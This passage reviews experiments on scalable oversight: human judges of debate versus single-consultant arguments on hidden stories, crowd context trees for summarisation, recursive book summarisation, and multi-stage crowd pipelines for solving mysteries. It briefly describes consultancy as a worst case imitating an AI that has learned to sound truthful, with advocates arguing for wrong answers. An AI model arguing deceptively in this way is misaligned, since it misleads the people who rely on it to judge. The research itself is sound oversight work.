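In a single round of arguments, a lie goes unanswered unless the other side anticipated it. In a follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had professional writers rebut the existing arguments and, if they wished, add snippets of their own. The researchers also chose their judges more carefully, trying out 32 freelancers and keeping the 16 who did best. The judges had five minutes for each judgment.

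These judges always had the passage and the snippets, and in one of two conditions they also had the arguments. They judged once after the opening round and again after the rebuttals, and they could abstain. At first the bonuses made it worthwhile to abstain when less than 60% sure of the answer. Parrish and colleagues later raised this threshold to 75% because judges were overconfident. The table gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

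| Threshold and judgment | Snippets only: right / wrong / abstained | Snippets and arguments: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, first | 74.8 / 17.1 / 8.0 | 72.8 / 20.4 / 6.8 |
| 60%, second | 74.8 / 17.5 / 7.7 | 72.2 / 20.7 / 7.1 |
| 75%, first | 63.3 / 13.7 / 23.0 | 60.6 / 13.3 / 26.1 |
| 75%, second | 66.7 / 13.7 / 19.6 | 64.7 / 13.3 / 22.0 |

Excluding abstentions, judges at the 60% threshold were right about 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them. At the 75% threshold, they were right 82% to 83% of the time in both conditions. None of these differences was statistically significant, nor was the difference between the first and second judgments. The arguments therefore did not become useful with extra time, better judges or a round of rebuttals.

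Poor writing did not obviously explain the result. When the researchers rated a sample from four stories, arguments and rebuttals both averaged above 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the rebuttals clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack. The raters did notice that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to debate. For these questions, the right answer was only better or more complete than the wrong one, so a writer could argue honestly for the wrong answer.

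### Judges who never see the story

Michael and colleagues got a more favourable result when they hid the story from the judge altogether. In their debates, two people who had read the story defended opposite answers. Each could write 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation, so the two together had the same limits as a single consultant. The debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns. The judge could question them and ended the debate when she had heard enough.

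Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, where two opponents chose the quotes, compared with 74% of the consultancies. They also needed fewer rounds (2.7 on average, compared with 4.0). Debaters quoted 3.5% of the average story, or roughly 970 characters, while consultants quoted 5.8%, or roughly 1,600. The debaters' 970 characters amount to about 170 words, which take about 45 seconds to read at a typical speed.

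Michael and colleagues give an example of how the second advocate helped. In a story about Cold War spies, a Russian agent called Pashkov sells small arms to some Cubans, and the question is why. One debater said that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, and quoted him telling the buyers that his side favours "any disturbance close to the United States". After the opening statements the judge put 70% on this answer. The other debater argued that Pashkov wanted the Cubans as scapegoats, and quoted passages in which he plants an invoice stolen from them in a stolen car and they complain that a fat little Russian has framed them. The judge ended at 99% for this answer, which was correct. She noted that these passages came later in the story and that the first debater had not contested them. In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the wrong answer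 and the judge did not reach the right one.

Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with language models as debaters and consultants, and people as judges. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21 based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions, without using the known answers. The judges spent five weeks on trial batches before the main test of 47 questions, which produced 953 judgments. Each transcript had three rounds and at most 900 words, whether it came from one consultant or two debaters.

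Accuracy was 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy. It made no difference whether judges could question the debaters between rounds or only read a finished transcript. In the preliminary experiments, which used other questions and variants of the set-up, judges of finished debates scored between 86% and 92%. Whenever both methods were tested, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

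Having an opponent does not guarantee that the judge sees the important passage. In 67% of the debates that misled Khan and colleagues' judges, the debater arguing for the correct answer had chosen quotations badly. Often that debater left out a sentence from the story that proved the point or refuted the opponent. Michael and colleagues found a similar fault in 46% of the debates that their judges got wrong, although most of their debaters had competitive experience. In the earlier formula, d is well below 1 even with a motivated opponent, so a judge should not take an opponent's silence as proof.

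### How large the effect is

Khan and colleagues also measured how accurately people answer from the question alone, which the original QuALITY data don't show. With two answer options, accuracy was 60%, based on 480 judgments of 24 questions. People who could work out the answers to 20% of the questions and guessed the rest would also score 60%, and they would score 40% with four options. This conversion is rough, but it supports the lower of the two estimates for Pang and colleagues' hurried readers, that they achieved only about 15% of the gain from reading the full article.

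For the ceiling, Michael and colleagues estimated that a perfect judge would match the answer key on about 92.5% of their questions, because their debaters sometimes thought that the key was wrong or that both answers were defensible. Applying this ceiling and the 60% floor to both studies gives the following shares:

| Study | Consultancy: accuracy | Share of the gap recovered | Debate: accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
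|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 74% | 43% | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | 78% | 55% | 88% | 86% |

The floor and ceiling come from different sets of questions, so these shares are approximate. Even so, people who have seen only 3% or 4% of a story can close most of the gap between the floor and a full reader's accuracy. Khan and colleagues calculate the same measure for language-model judges and call it performance gap recovered.

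Debate's advantage over consultancy is harder to interpret because it depends on how often the consultant is wrong. In both studies, consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case, meant to imitate an AI system that has learned to sound truthful. If consultants instead argued for the right answer 90% of the time, and judges remained as accurate with each kind of consultant as they were in the experiment, judges would be right in about 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60%, or 85%, of cases, which is as good as debate. An opponent therefore helps most when there is serious reason to distrust the person choosing the excerpts.

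Michael and colleagues' comparison also has weaknesses that they acknowledge. They began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancies only in June, when some participants had changed and those who remained had more practice with debates. The difference in accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.04, and 0.049 after adjusting for who judged). There were only 19 participants, six of them from the research team, and they worked as both judges and debaters, so they knew the tricks of both roles. Khan and colleagues' larger and better controlled experiment makes it less likely that the result was an accident, although its debaters were models trained to be honest, and such models may argue poorly for wrong answers.

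Accuracy alone also hides how confident judges were when they were wrong. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. A judge who says 50% at once and stops scores −1. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so judges of consultancies would have scored better by not listening at all. They were right three times out of four, but the formula punishes confident mistakes severely. Someone who puts 95% on the wrong answer scores −4.3 before the deduction for length, and it takes between three and four equally confident correct answers to make up for it.

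Even in debates, Michael and colleagues' judges were right only 88% of the time when they claimed at least 95% confidence. Khan and colleagues' judges were instead underconfident in debates. A combiner that discarded every debate judgment with a stated confidence below 75% would keep 65% of the questions and be right on 94% of those. Pooling the judgments of up to six people on the same debate question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Stated confidence can therefore be useful to a combiner, but only after someone checks that it matches the subworkers' accuracy.

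The judges in both studies knew nothing about the stories and had no stake in the answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, on which many would already have had opinions. They were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, and debate again did better than consultancy. No text was hidden from these judges, so their accuracy cannot be compared directly with the results for stories. But hearing two sides rather than one seems to help even when judges already have opinions.

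### Why the studies seem to disagree

Michael and colleagues offer several reasons why debate helped their judges and not those in the two earlier studies. Their debates had no fixed length, so an opponent could always answer a lie. Their judges could also ask questions, and had to rely on the debaters because the story was hidden, whereas Parrish and colleagues' judges could skim the passage themselves.

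Khan and colleagues' results count against the first two reasons. Their debates stopped after three rounds, and judges who only read the transcript did as well as judges who asked questions. Three rounds may be enough where two are not, but the two-turn study showed no sign of gradual improvement with more rounds.

The hidden story is a better candidate, though the difference in what judges knew at the start was not large. People with 90 seconds and no help got 63% to 70% of Parrish and colleagues' questions right, and people with no text at all got 60% of Khan and colleagues' questions right. The questions were different, so it is uncertain how much the 90 seconds helped. How people used their time may matter more. A judge with the passage can ignore an argument and look for the answer herself, while a judge who can't see the story has to work out which debater's account fits the quotations.

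The biggest difference, however, is in what the researchers compared. Parrish and colleagues compared snippets from both sides with the same snippets plus arguments. Michael and colleagues, and Khan and colleagues, compared two advocates with one, and each advocate supplied both quotations and arguments. The snippets in the earlier studies already showed judges passages that the other side would rather leave out, which are the main thing an opponent adds. The amount of text was also similar, with 2.4 snippets per answer, each at most 250 characters long, for a total of up to about 1,200 characters.

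The results are compatible. In all four studies, people did well when they saw passages chosen by both sides, and only the two earlier studies tested whether arguments add anything to the passages. A fair test with a hidden story would show some judges both sides' quotations without arguments. Khan and colleagues ran this test only with language models as judges, which were more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Their human judges also favored quotations, with 13 of the 16 who answered a survey saying they relied mostly on them.

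The spy story is a reason to keep the debaters' arguments for now. The quotation about causing a disturbance is accurate, and a reader who saw it without comment might well accept it as Pashkov's motive. The judge changed her mind partly because a debater explained that the arrests came after the sale. But the software also listed all the quotations in story order, so an attentive reader might have worked this out without the debater.

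## Workers who each see one part of a story

When workers each get one chunk of a story, nobody has chosen their text with the whole story in mind, as debaters do when they choose quotations. Verroios and Bernstein designed context trees to give such workers an overview of the whole story. They tested the procedure on a story whose solution depends on two details that seem trivial when they occur.

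### The snow and the hot wall

In Barbara D'Amato's detective story *Hard Feelings*, two police officers, Figueroa and Bennis, find a man lying on the floor of a burning apartment. Both touch him, then leave him behind while they rescue a baby. Figueroa later says he was already dead, because his forehead was cold. Bennis says he was still warm. Their superiors suspect that Figueroa left a living man to burn and made up her account afterwards, and she may lose her job.

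She clears herself with two cups of water, one hot and one cold. Her commander dips the fingers of one hand in each, then touches her forearm with both hands. The arm feels cold to the hand from the hot water and warm to the other. Just before the officers touched the man, Figueroa had felt her way along a hot wall, while Bennis had been outside handling snow.

The piece with the snow describes a different man, who runs out of the apartment with his hair and jacket on fire. Bennis chases him down the stairs, rolls him in the snow and slaps more on his burns to cool them. The snow already has a purpose in this scene, so nothing suggests that it will matter again. A worker who has only this piece might call the piece important, because a man on fire is dramatic. But if she had to summarize it in one sentence, she could reasonably write that Bennis saved a burning man and leave out the snow.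 The wall is even easier to overlook, because it appears in half a sentence, where Figueroa touches it while crawling back into the apartment.

More time might have helped the people who had 40 seconds with an article, but this worker could study her piece all day without learning that two officers disagree about the temperature of a body.

### Summaries up, ratings down

Verroios and Bernstein used a two-phase procedure to rate the importance of each of the story's 29 pieces, so that someone could shorten the story by keeping only the highest-rated ones.

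At the first level, four workers independently read each group of four consecutive pieces, about 580 words in total, and each writes a short summary. At the next level, a worker receives the four summaries written for each of three neighbouring groups, votes for the most informative one for each group, and writes one summary covering all three groups. Other workers merge the results in the same way until a single summary, the root, covers the whole story. A story of 29 pieces takes three levels, with about eight groups at the bottom, three in the middle and one at the top.

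Each worker also picks the original piece that best represents her part of the story, and it is passed up with the summaries. People at the higher levels work mostly from relayed messages but still see a little of the author's own text.

In the second phase, other workers start from the root and rate the parts below it, then the parts of those parts, and finally the original pieces. Before rating anything, a worker reads the summaries that lead from the root down to her part of the tree. For each item, she describes the most important event and rates that event from 1 to 7. Writing the description ensures that she has read the material. Rating an event rather than a summary makes long or detailed summaries less likely to get high ratings for their length.

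The raw ratings can't simply go into one ranking. People tend to overrate whatever they have spent time on, and one worker's 5 may mean the same as another's 7. Verroios and Bernstein therefore rescale them:

score of an item = (its rating ÷ the highest rating that worker gave in the group) × score of the parent

Suppose the parent has a score of 0.5 and a worker rates the three items below it 3, 3 and 6. The first two items each score 3/6 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the third scores 6/6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Ratings of 1, 1 and 2 would give the same scores, so it doesn't matter whether a worker is generous or strict. If a second worker rates the items 2, 6 and 6, her scores are 0.17, 0.5 and 0.5, and the averages for the two workers are 0.21, 0.38 and 0.5. In the experiment, each final score was the average of four workers' scores.

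No item can score higher than its parent, which keeps the scenes of a minor subplot from crowding out the main plot. But a mistake near the top limits everything below it. If workers give the section with the snow a score of 0.2, the snow scene can't score more than 0.2, even if everyone who rates it understands why it matters.

Sheinfeld (2016), in *Video Summarization using Causality Graphs*, applied context trees to videos and described a related weakness. Workers can miss the connection between an important event near the end and its cause near the beginning. The cause may then get a low rating and be left out of the shortened video, which leaves a gap in the story. Sheinfeld added a step in which workers judge which events cause which others, and reported that this improved the summaries.

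### How close the tree came to full reading

Verroios and Bernstein tested the tree on *Hard Feelings* and on *The Master Plan*, a 104-minute film divided into 30 scenes. They compared four ways of getting ratings from workers on Mechanical Turk. Isolated readers saw four consecutive pieces and nothing else. Full readers read the whole story or watched the whole film. A third group rated pieces through the complete tree. A fourth group saw four pieces and the root summary but skipped the downward phase.

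The standard came from four freelancers with experience of reviewing films and novels, who went through everything and ranked the 15 most important pieces. The average rank correlation between two of them was 0.74 for the story and 0.86 for the film, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

Accuracy here means precision at k, the share of a method's k highest-rated pieces that are also among the freelancers' top k. In the sample ranking that Verroios and Bernstein print, the tree and the freelancers share three of their top five pieces (the snow scene, the hot wall and the cups of water), so precision at 5 is 60%.

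Picking pieces of the story at random would give an expected precision of 21% at k = 6 and 52% at k = 15, so the methods tend to look more alike as k grows. Very small values of k are also unreliable, because the top five pieces were about equally important and the freelancers often ordered them differently.

For the film, the tree's precision was 200% to 300% higher than isolated readers' for k below 9, and close to full readers' for k above 4. For the story, it was on average 50% higher than isolated readers' for k below 12, and within 5 percentage points of full readers' for k above 7. Verroios and Bernstein tested the differences at k = 6, which keeps about a fifth of the pieces of the story or film.

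| Comparison at k = 6 | Story | Film |
|---|---|---|
| Full readers and tree | Full readers significantly better | No significant difference |
| Tree and root summary alone | No significant difference | Tree significantly better |
| Tree and isolated readers | Tree significantly better | Tree significantly better |

The abstract calls the tree's ratings "nearly as accurate" as those of people who saw everything. That fairly describes the size of the gap, but for the story the gap was statistically significant.

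The tests are weaker evidence than they seem. Verroios and Bernstein collected ten ratings for each item, formed all 210 possible sets of four, and repeatedly drew 100 of these sets. Given the spread they report, a difference of roughly 4 percentage points, or about a quarter of one piece out of six, would count as significant. The sets also overlap, because they come from the same ten ratings, and they all depend on the same summaries. The tests therefore give little evidence about what would happen if new workers summarised the story again, and none about other stories.

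A firmer result is that, for the film, the tree's ranking moved closer to the freelancers' as the number of ratings per scene rose from two to eight, but the isolated readers' ranking did not. Averaging ratings cancels out individual quirks, but it can't supply information that all the raters lack.

### Why the root summary was enough for the story

Verroios and Bernstein attribute the difference between the story and the film to the content of the root summaries. The story's summary briefly mentioned almost all the important parts of the plot, so a worker could see where her pieces belonged. The film's summary covered 104 minutes in about 120 words. It described a religious girl caught between her scientist grandfather and her fundamentalist father, but a worker with four scenes of family conversation would still have trouble telling which scenes mattered. The summaries further down the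 tree gave her the missing detail.

The story is also easier than it looks, because in the scene with the cups Figueroa tells her superiors about both the snow and the hot wall. Whoever summarised that scene would have learned about both clues, even if the summaries of earlier scenes had left them out. Once the explanation was in the root summary, a worker with the snow scene could recognise that scene's importance.

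Detective stories usually end with an explanation of this kind, but many other texts don't. If Figueroa had never explained herself, both clues would have had to survive several rounds of summarising by workers with no reason to keep them, and someone at the top would have had to connect them. Verroios and Bernstein's result doesn't show that a tree of workers can do this.

### What the extra cost buys

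Splitting the work cost more than having people read or watch everything.

| Who rated the pieces | Story | Film |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated readers | $22 | $60 |
| Full readers on Mechanical Turk | $40 | $80 |
| Workers in the tree | $70 | $210 |
| Freelancers who set the standard | $80 | $160 |

For the story, the tree cost $30 more than having the whole story read and gave slightly worse ratings. For the film, it cost more than hiring the experienced freelancers whose ranking it was supposed to match.

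A longer text would not change this. Suppose a text has n pieces, each taking T minutes to read, and r workers do every task. Isolated readers then need Trn minutes in total. If each worker in the tree handles b items at a time, Verroios and Bernstein estimate the total for the tree at

2Trn + 3Tr(n − 1) ÷ (b − 1)

The first term covers the original pieces, which workers go through once on the way up the tree and once on the way down. The second covers reading, writing and rating at the higher levels. With 30 scenes of 3 minutes, four workers per task, b = 3 and pay of $10 an hour, the formula gives $207 for the tree and $60 for isolated readers, close to the actual payments for the film.

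For a long text, the tree takes about 2 + 3/(b − 1) times as much work as isolated reading, or 3 times as much if b = 4. Full reading by r people takes about as much work as isolated reading, since r people still read every piece. With b = 4, the tree therefore takes about three times as much work as full reading, however much longer the text gets.

The tree costs more, but it limits how much any one person has to read. Each person rating *Hard Feelings* through the tree needed at most a few pieces of the story and some short summaries. People can also work at the same time. The upward phase has to go level by level, but all the downward ratings can be made at once because the rescaling can wait until they are in. The story therefore needs four rounds of work.

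A text a thousand times as long would have over 4 million words and take one person about 310 hours to read at 225 words a minute. A tree that merged three summaries at a time would need only six or seven more rounds than the story did. The tree therefore makes sense when no one is willing to read the whole text, or when the result is needed sooner than one person could finish reading. But a taller tree has more levels where a worker can drop a detail or pass on a mistake, and the experiment tested only a short one. Merging more summaries at a time would reduce the number of levels, but each worker would have more to read.

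### From important scenes to answers

Rating a scene is easier than answering questions about it in that a worker can rate it correctly while missing details that an answer would need. For example, a worker can correctly give the snow scene a high rating because of the burning man without noticing the snow, but must notice the snow to explain why the body felt warm to Bennis. Questions can also be about details that no sensible summary would keep, such as what the officers carried out of the apartment.

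But a subworker who knows the question has some guidance that the tree's first summarisers lacked. If she knows that one officer found the body warm and the other found it cold, she may well notice that Bennis had been handling snow. The experiment didn't test this, because its workers weren't given a question about the plot.

The person running the task also gave the workers a list of standard names for the main characters, which everyone had to use. Otherwise one summary might mention Suze and another Officer Figueroa, and a worker merging the summaries could take them for different people. Verroios and Bernstein expected that software could eventually produce such a list. But identifying the main characters, and which names belong to the same person, requires knowledge of the whole text. If a story's twist is that two characters are the same person, the list would either reveal the twist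 or be wrong.

In another test, Verroios and Bernstein used a puzzle to show how knowledge of the whole can correct earlier mistakes. Workers looked for related words in a 680 by 680 grid. The positions of those words formed letters and numbers, and sequences of these formed a picture of a tennis player. After the upward phase, most of the player's racket and torso were missing. Other workers then used the rough picture to judge which letters and numbers belonged to it, and the missing parts became much clearer.

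The puzzle suggests that a scheme for answering questions should send workers back to the text once someone has a rough idea of the answer. In the story experiment, workers in the downward phase rated the pieces again using the summaries, but nobody used what they found to correct the summaries.

### People at single points of a book

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used a similar tree for whole novels, with a language model writing most of the summaries. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents the project as a test of ways to supervise AI systems on tasks whose results are difficult or slow for people to evaluate. The people who trained the model, a version of GPT-3, worked much as subworkers would, on one point of the tree at a time, either writing a summary or choosing the better of two that the model had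 written.

The books averaged over 100,000 words, and a program cut each into about 200 passages. A person needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, then another 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Reading an entire book took over 12 hours, and summarising it took over an hour more. Wu and colleagues estimate that this is over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree.

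They also gave each worker summaries of the preceding parts of the book, which the first summarisers of *Hard Feelings* did not have. From these she can learn who the characters are and what has just happened, but not which details will matter later. Wu and colleagues give mystery novels as an example of this problem.

The workers had to judge each summary only against the text they were shown. In one passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The model took this for a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter shows that it is an invitation to dance. A worker who saw only the passage would have had little reason to object. Higher in the tree, workers compared summaries with the earlier summaries they were based on, so a summary that faithfully repeated an earlier error counted as accurate.

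Wu and colleagues then had people read 40 recent books in full and rate the model's summaries of them. These ratings were significantly lower than the ratings for any of the separate tasks in the tree, which the researchers attribute to errors accumulating from level to level. Ratings of separate steps can therefore make the final summary seem better than it is. Workers also agreed less about which summary was better when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

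Wu and colleagues considered letting workers consult the original book when their material was confusing or contradictory. They decided against it because the model could read only short texts and the change would have made the workers' task harder. They told workers to mark uncertainty in square brackets, for instance with "[maybe]". A combiner could use these marks to decide which passages to recheck, but only where the subworker realises that she is unsure, so the proposal of marriage would probably have gone unmarked.

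Summaries may lose some information even if nobody makes a mistake. Wu and colleagues describe a novel in which love or resentment grows through many small details. Each detail is too minor to include in its chapter's summary, so the summary of the book may miss a main theme. Unlike in the scene with the cups, no character puts the clues together for the reader.

In a small test, Wu and colleagues checked whether the model's final summaries answered 100 questions about books and film scripts. The ordinary summaries fully answered 10. When the model received the question at every point in the tree, with instructions to answer it or pass on relevant information, the result fully answered 29. The exact numbers reflect a weak model, and some of the questions seemed to be about a different book from the one supplied. Supplying the question also means running the whole tree again for each new one.

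### Sorting a collection without seeing it

People who sort a large collection face a similar problem, because a good category depends on items they may not have seen. In *Cascade*, Chilton, Little and colleagues (2013) wanted crowds to build a system of categories for collections such as 100 pieces of travel advice. In an early version, workers saw eight to ten items and had to suggest categories that fitted at least two of them. They produced labels such as "good tips", which fit almost anything.

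Chilton and colleagues got better labels by letting workers suggest a category for each item separately. A worker who sees one tip about airport security can guess from general knowledge, without an overview, that a large collection of travel advice will contain others. This is less likely to work for a story, because a worker would not realize from general knowledge about fires or police work that the snow matters.

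Workers' choice of categories also depended on what else was on the screen. They tended to pick at least one category for an item even when none fitted well, so Chilton and colleagues added a second vote limited to the plausible categories. The finished procedure reached 80% to 90% of the experts' level of agreement, but needed six times as much labour.

*Alloy* (Chang, Kittur and Hahn, 2016) instead let workers look around the collection. Each worker started with four random items and could replace any of them with another random item until she was confident that the four belonged in different categories. Almost all workers did this, and they looked at 15 items on average, from collections of 75 to 160. They then searched the collection for items similar to their four. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Crowd synthesis* (André, Kittur and Dow, 2014), as finding that workers create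 better categories when they see more items.

In Chang and colleagues' test, 84% of the resulting categories matched those of people who had read everything, compared with 50% for a simplified version of Cascade. Their method also cost less, at an average of $20 compared with $71. The better overview accounts for only part of this improvement, because Chang and colleagues also used machine learning to extend the workers' judgments to the remaining items.

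Random sampling suits a collection with many similar items, since a few examples are enough to show each category, but a story may have only one passage that explains a clue. If the worker with the snow scene saw four other pieces of *Hard Feelings* chosen at random, she would have a one in seven chance of seeing the cups of water.

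## Findings passed from one worker to the next

The workers who summarised *Hard Feelings* all did much the same job at different levels of the tree. In other schemes, one worker decides what is worth reading, another takes notes on it, and a third draws a conclusion from the notes. In *Dropping the Baton*, Li and colleagues followed such a sequence from start to finish to see where the answer was lost.

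### Fifteen reports and one question

The material came from a training exercise for intelligence analysts. Every worker was told that four named terrorists would set off a C-4 explosive at 9 a.m. on 30 April 2003, and the question was where. The evidence is in 15 fictional reports, most about 400 words long. Ten contain some relevant information mixed with irrelevant material, and the other five describe similar plots with similar dates and weapons in order to mislead.

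A reader has to infer that the target is the New York Stock Exchange. One terrorist, Joed Shearper, works for a vending-machine company under the name Devon Citopper, and the job gives him access to the exchange. Another keeps the explosive in his carpet shop in North Bergen, New Jersey. Shearper shares an apartment in Queens with a third terrorist, and someone calls the shop from there to say he will pick up a carpet.

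The work passed through five stages.

| Stage | What a worker does | How the answers combine |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Rates the relevance of each report from 0 to 100 | A report stays if most of three workers rate it above 50 |
| Extract | Writes the important facts as short sentences | A second worker corrects the list and adds to it |
| Tag | Marks each fact with any possible target it mentions and the known facts it bears on | Majority of three; the facts about each place then form its profile |
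| Compare | Judges how likely each place is to be the target | Highest average rating, or repeated votes until one place remains |
| Write | Explains why the winning place is the target | A second worker revises the text |

Only the workers in the first two stages see the reports. Everyone else works from relayed messages.

Li and colleagues varied the quality of the input and the amount each worker received. In one run, workers at every stage got correct input, adapted from the exercise's answer sheet, and each handled a single item (a report, a fact or a profile). In the other three runs, workers got what the previous workers had produced, and each handled one item, three items or all of them, depending on the run. The four runs used 325 workers from Mechanical Turk, including some who repeated the last stage to provide more data.

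None of the three runs with crowd-made input produced the exchange as the answer. The top answer was the apartment in Queens in the one-item run, with "USA" a close second, New York State in the three-item run, and Springfield, Virginia, in the all-item run. Li and colleagues count the Queens apartment and New York State as close answers. Both are geographically close, but neither would help anyone find the bomb.

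No one in the experiment read all 15 reports, so it can't show how much dividing the work reduced accuracy. The reports total roughly 6,500 words, which one person could read in half an hour. That person might not solve the mystery either, since earlier work suggested that it is difficult even for one committed analyst.

### The reports that only made sense together

In the one-item run, the filter kept seven of the ten relevant reports and two of the five irrelevant ones. Two of the rejected reports mentioned terrorists only by their aliases, which were explained in a different report. A worker who sees only a report about Devon Citopper has no reason to connect him with any of the four names she was given, so she reasonably rejects it. A majority vote doesn't correct this error, because the other two workers lack the same information.

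The filter in this run also removed the only report about the stock exchange, so the correct answer was lost at the first of five stages. In the other two runs, workers could compare several reports at that stage, and they kept that one. But nobody in any of the three runs wrote down a fact about the exchange during extraction, the second stage, so the other two runs lost the answer there.

Information about aliases was lost just as easily. Extractors left it out, and taggers marked facts about aliases as containing no relevant evidence. The fact that two names belong to the same person looks irrelevant to anyone who doesn't also know something about each name.

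The arithmetic is unkind to answers that depend on several such facts. Suppose each stage passes on a relevant fact with probability s, there are k stages, and the answer needs n facts, each of which survives or disappears independently of the others. The chance that all of them reach the end is

s^(k × n)

With s = 0.8 and the four stages before the writing, one fact gets through 41% of the time. The exchange needs at least two facts, the alias and the job, and if they are independent, both get through only 17% of the time. Real facts are not independent, since a worker who notices one may look for the other, but she can only do this if both are in her portion.

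### Inherited, compounded and accidentally cured

Li and colleagues sorted the workers' mistakes into five types. One type, insufficient context, is the alias case. The other four occurred even when workers had the context they needed.

Some workers misinterpreted the text. One extractor wrote that the owner of the carpet shop would pick up the carpet, when he was selling it. Some forgot the known facts. A tagger proposed the basement of the carpet shop as the target, although the explosive was there only until 26 April, four days before the attack. Others misunderstood the task. One rejected a report on how the attack may have been funded because it gave no clue to the location. Some made little effort. One explained a rating with the word "goode", and three who wrote final accounts in June 2019 copied news articles about that year's Easter bombings in Sri Lanka.

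Extraction caused the most trouble. Workers recovered only about half of the important facts. They reported that someone had thrown a cigarette into a waste basket in a carpet shop, but not that the resulting fire led firemen to cartons of C-4. Workers with crowd-made input extracted more of the right facts than those with correct input, although they had three fewer relevant reports. Li and colleagues suspected that people were doing the minimum, so they repeated the stage with 38 new workers and required at least two facts from each. Most wrote two, and overall quality did not improve. Differences between individual workers evidently mattered more at this stage than differences in the input, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting small differences between the runs.

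Later workers can repeat an earlier worker's mistake, make it worse or correct it by accident. In the one-item run, workers at the comparison stage could not vote for the exchange because it was no longer on the list. The misreading about the carpet remained in the final account, and three of the four extra accounts that Li and colleagues collected for this run repeated it.

Errors compounded from one stage to the next. Two of the irrelevant reports passed the filter, and by the tagging stage three of the eight candidate places came from irrelevant reports. Writers then joined unrelated events into one plot because the dates were close together.

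Later workers corrected earlier mistakes when they could find no use for a finding. Taggers dropped some irrelevant facts because they saw no link to the terrorists, the weapon or the date. In the comparison stage, workers rejected places that were not worth attacking. Some also worked out that the "carpet" was the explosive and guessed that the target must be near New Jersey.

Li and colleagues conclude that later stages reduced both the inclusion of irrelevant material and the loss of relevant material. Their examples support the first claim better than the second, because a worker can discard an irrelevant fact using common sense alone but needs the reports to restore a missing one. The guess about New Jersey narrowed the search but did not recover the exchange. It is therefore safer for workers at an early stage to keep items they are unsure about.

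At the last stage, writers given correct input included all six key facts in their account, while those given crowd-made input included one. However, the correct input at this stage was the profile of the stock exchange, which already contained the answer. The result shows that people can write up a solution from good notes, which is much easier than finding one.

Most workers accepted what they received as correct. Experts usually go back to the raw material, but workers after the extraction stage did not have it. Some noticed that their input was poor and said what was missing, and Li and colleagues suggest using such complaints to send work back to the previous stage. Li's dissertation, *Solving Mysteries with Crowds* (2020), describes a tool that lets a novice auditor inspect the whole chain, identify the important problems and write new tasks for workers to fix them.

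### How much to give each worker

The three runs with crowd-made input differ in how many items each worker handled.

| | One item | Three items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant reports kept, out of 10 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Irrelevant reports kept, out of 5 | 2 | 1 or 3 | 4 |
| Facts extracted | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Relevant reports that extractors ignored | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Low-effort explanations in the filter, out of 45 | 1 | 7 | 30 |
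| Final answer | Apartment in Queens | New York State | Springfield, Virginia |

Li and colleagues give two different counts of irrelevant reports for the three-item run, so the table shows both.

The filter step seems to work better when workers see three reports at a time instead of one. A program had grouped reports that shared names and places, which gave workers a chance to spot indirect connections. Workers who saw all 15 reports at once found connections even between unrelated ones. One linked a phone call from the Netherlands to Dutch passports that belonged to a different crime. With all 15 reports in view, the filter step kept 14 of them.

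In the extraction stage, workers given larger portions extracted fewer facts. Workers with more reports could combine them, and one worker in the three-item run matched the addresses behind some phone numbers with the owners' employers. But they also skipped whole reports, perhaps because a person with 14 reports and an empty form can write down a few striking facts and feel that she has finished.

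The 30 poor explanations in the all-item run came from only two people. Three workers had to explain their ratings of all 15 reports, and two of them made little effort. With three different people, there might have been none. Each run also took place only once, so chance could account for much of the table.

Larger portions also gave workers both more context and more work. A worker with 15 reports has 15 times as many ratings and explanations to write as a worker with one. Li and colleagues recommend asking for one explanation per task rather than one per item. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing a worker several reports and asking her about only one. If she then recognised the alias and still did careful work, the problem with large portions would be the workload rather than the reading.

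Larger portions helped most in the comparison stage. Workers who saw several places side by side reasoned sensibly and could rule some out, although the right answer was not on their list. None of them gave a low-effort explanation. One recognised the area code of some suspicious calls as one from Virginia. Another chose Springfield by elimination, because two of the other places had no direct link to the terrorists and the third looked like a home address. Li and colleagues consider this better reasoned than choosing the apartment, though Springfield is much farther from the exchange.

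### Why the easier mysteries worked

A year earlier, Li, Luther and North (2018), in *CrowdIA*, had tried a similar sequence of stages on three mysteries, and workers solved two. In the easiest, somebody has trampled a freshly watered flowerbed, and one of three girls has mud on her shoes. Five workers, one per stage, identified her from three short documents. The second resembles the board game Clue, with nine documents and three murder suspects. The 76 workers named the right suspect, and a second run reached the same answer. A guess would be right a third of the time, so these successes are modest, but the workers also gave the right reasons.

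The third mystery was another version of the stock exchange plot, with 13 reports and 135 workers. This time the exchange reached the last round of the comparison stage but lost by one vote to North Bergen, where the terrorists had stored the explosive.

It got that far partly because of how the filter worked. Software automatically kept the seven reports that mentioned one of the key facts directly. Workers rated the other six, and reports that shared names or places were shown to them together. They kept all three indirectly relevant reports and one irrelevant one. In a preliminary study without this grouping, workers had not recognised the indirectly relevant reports. Grouping can therefore partly solve the alias problem, as long as someone or something can tell which reports belong together.

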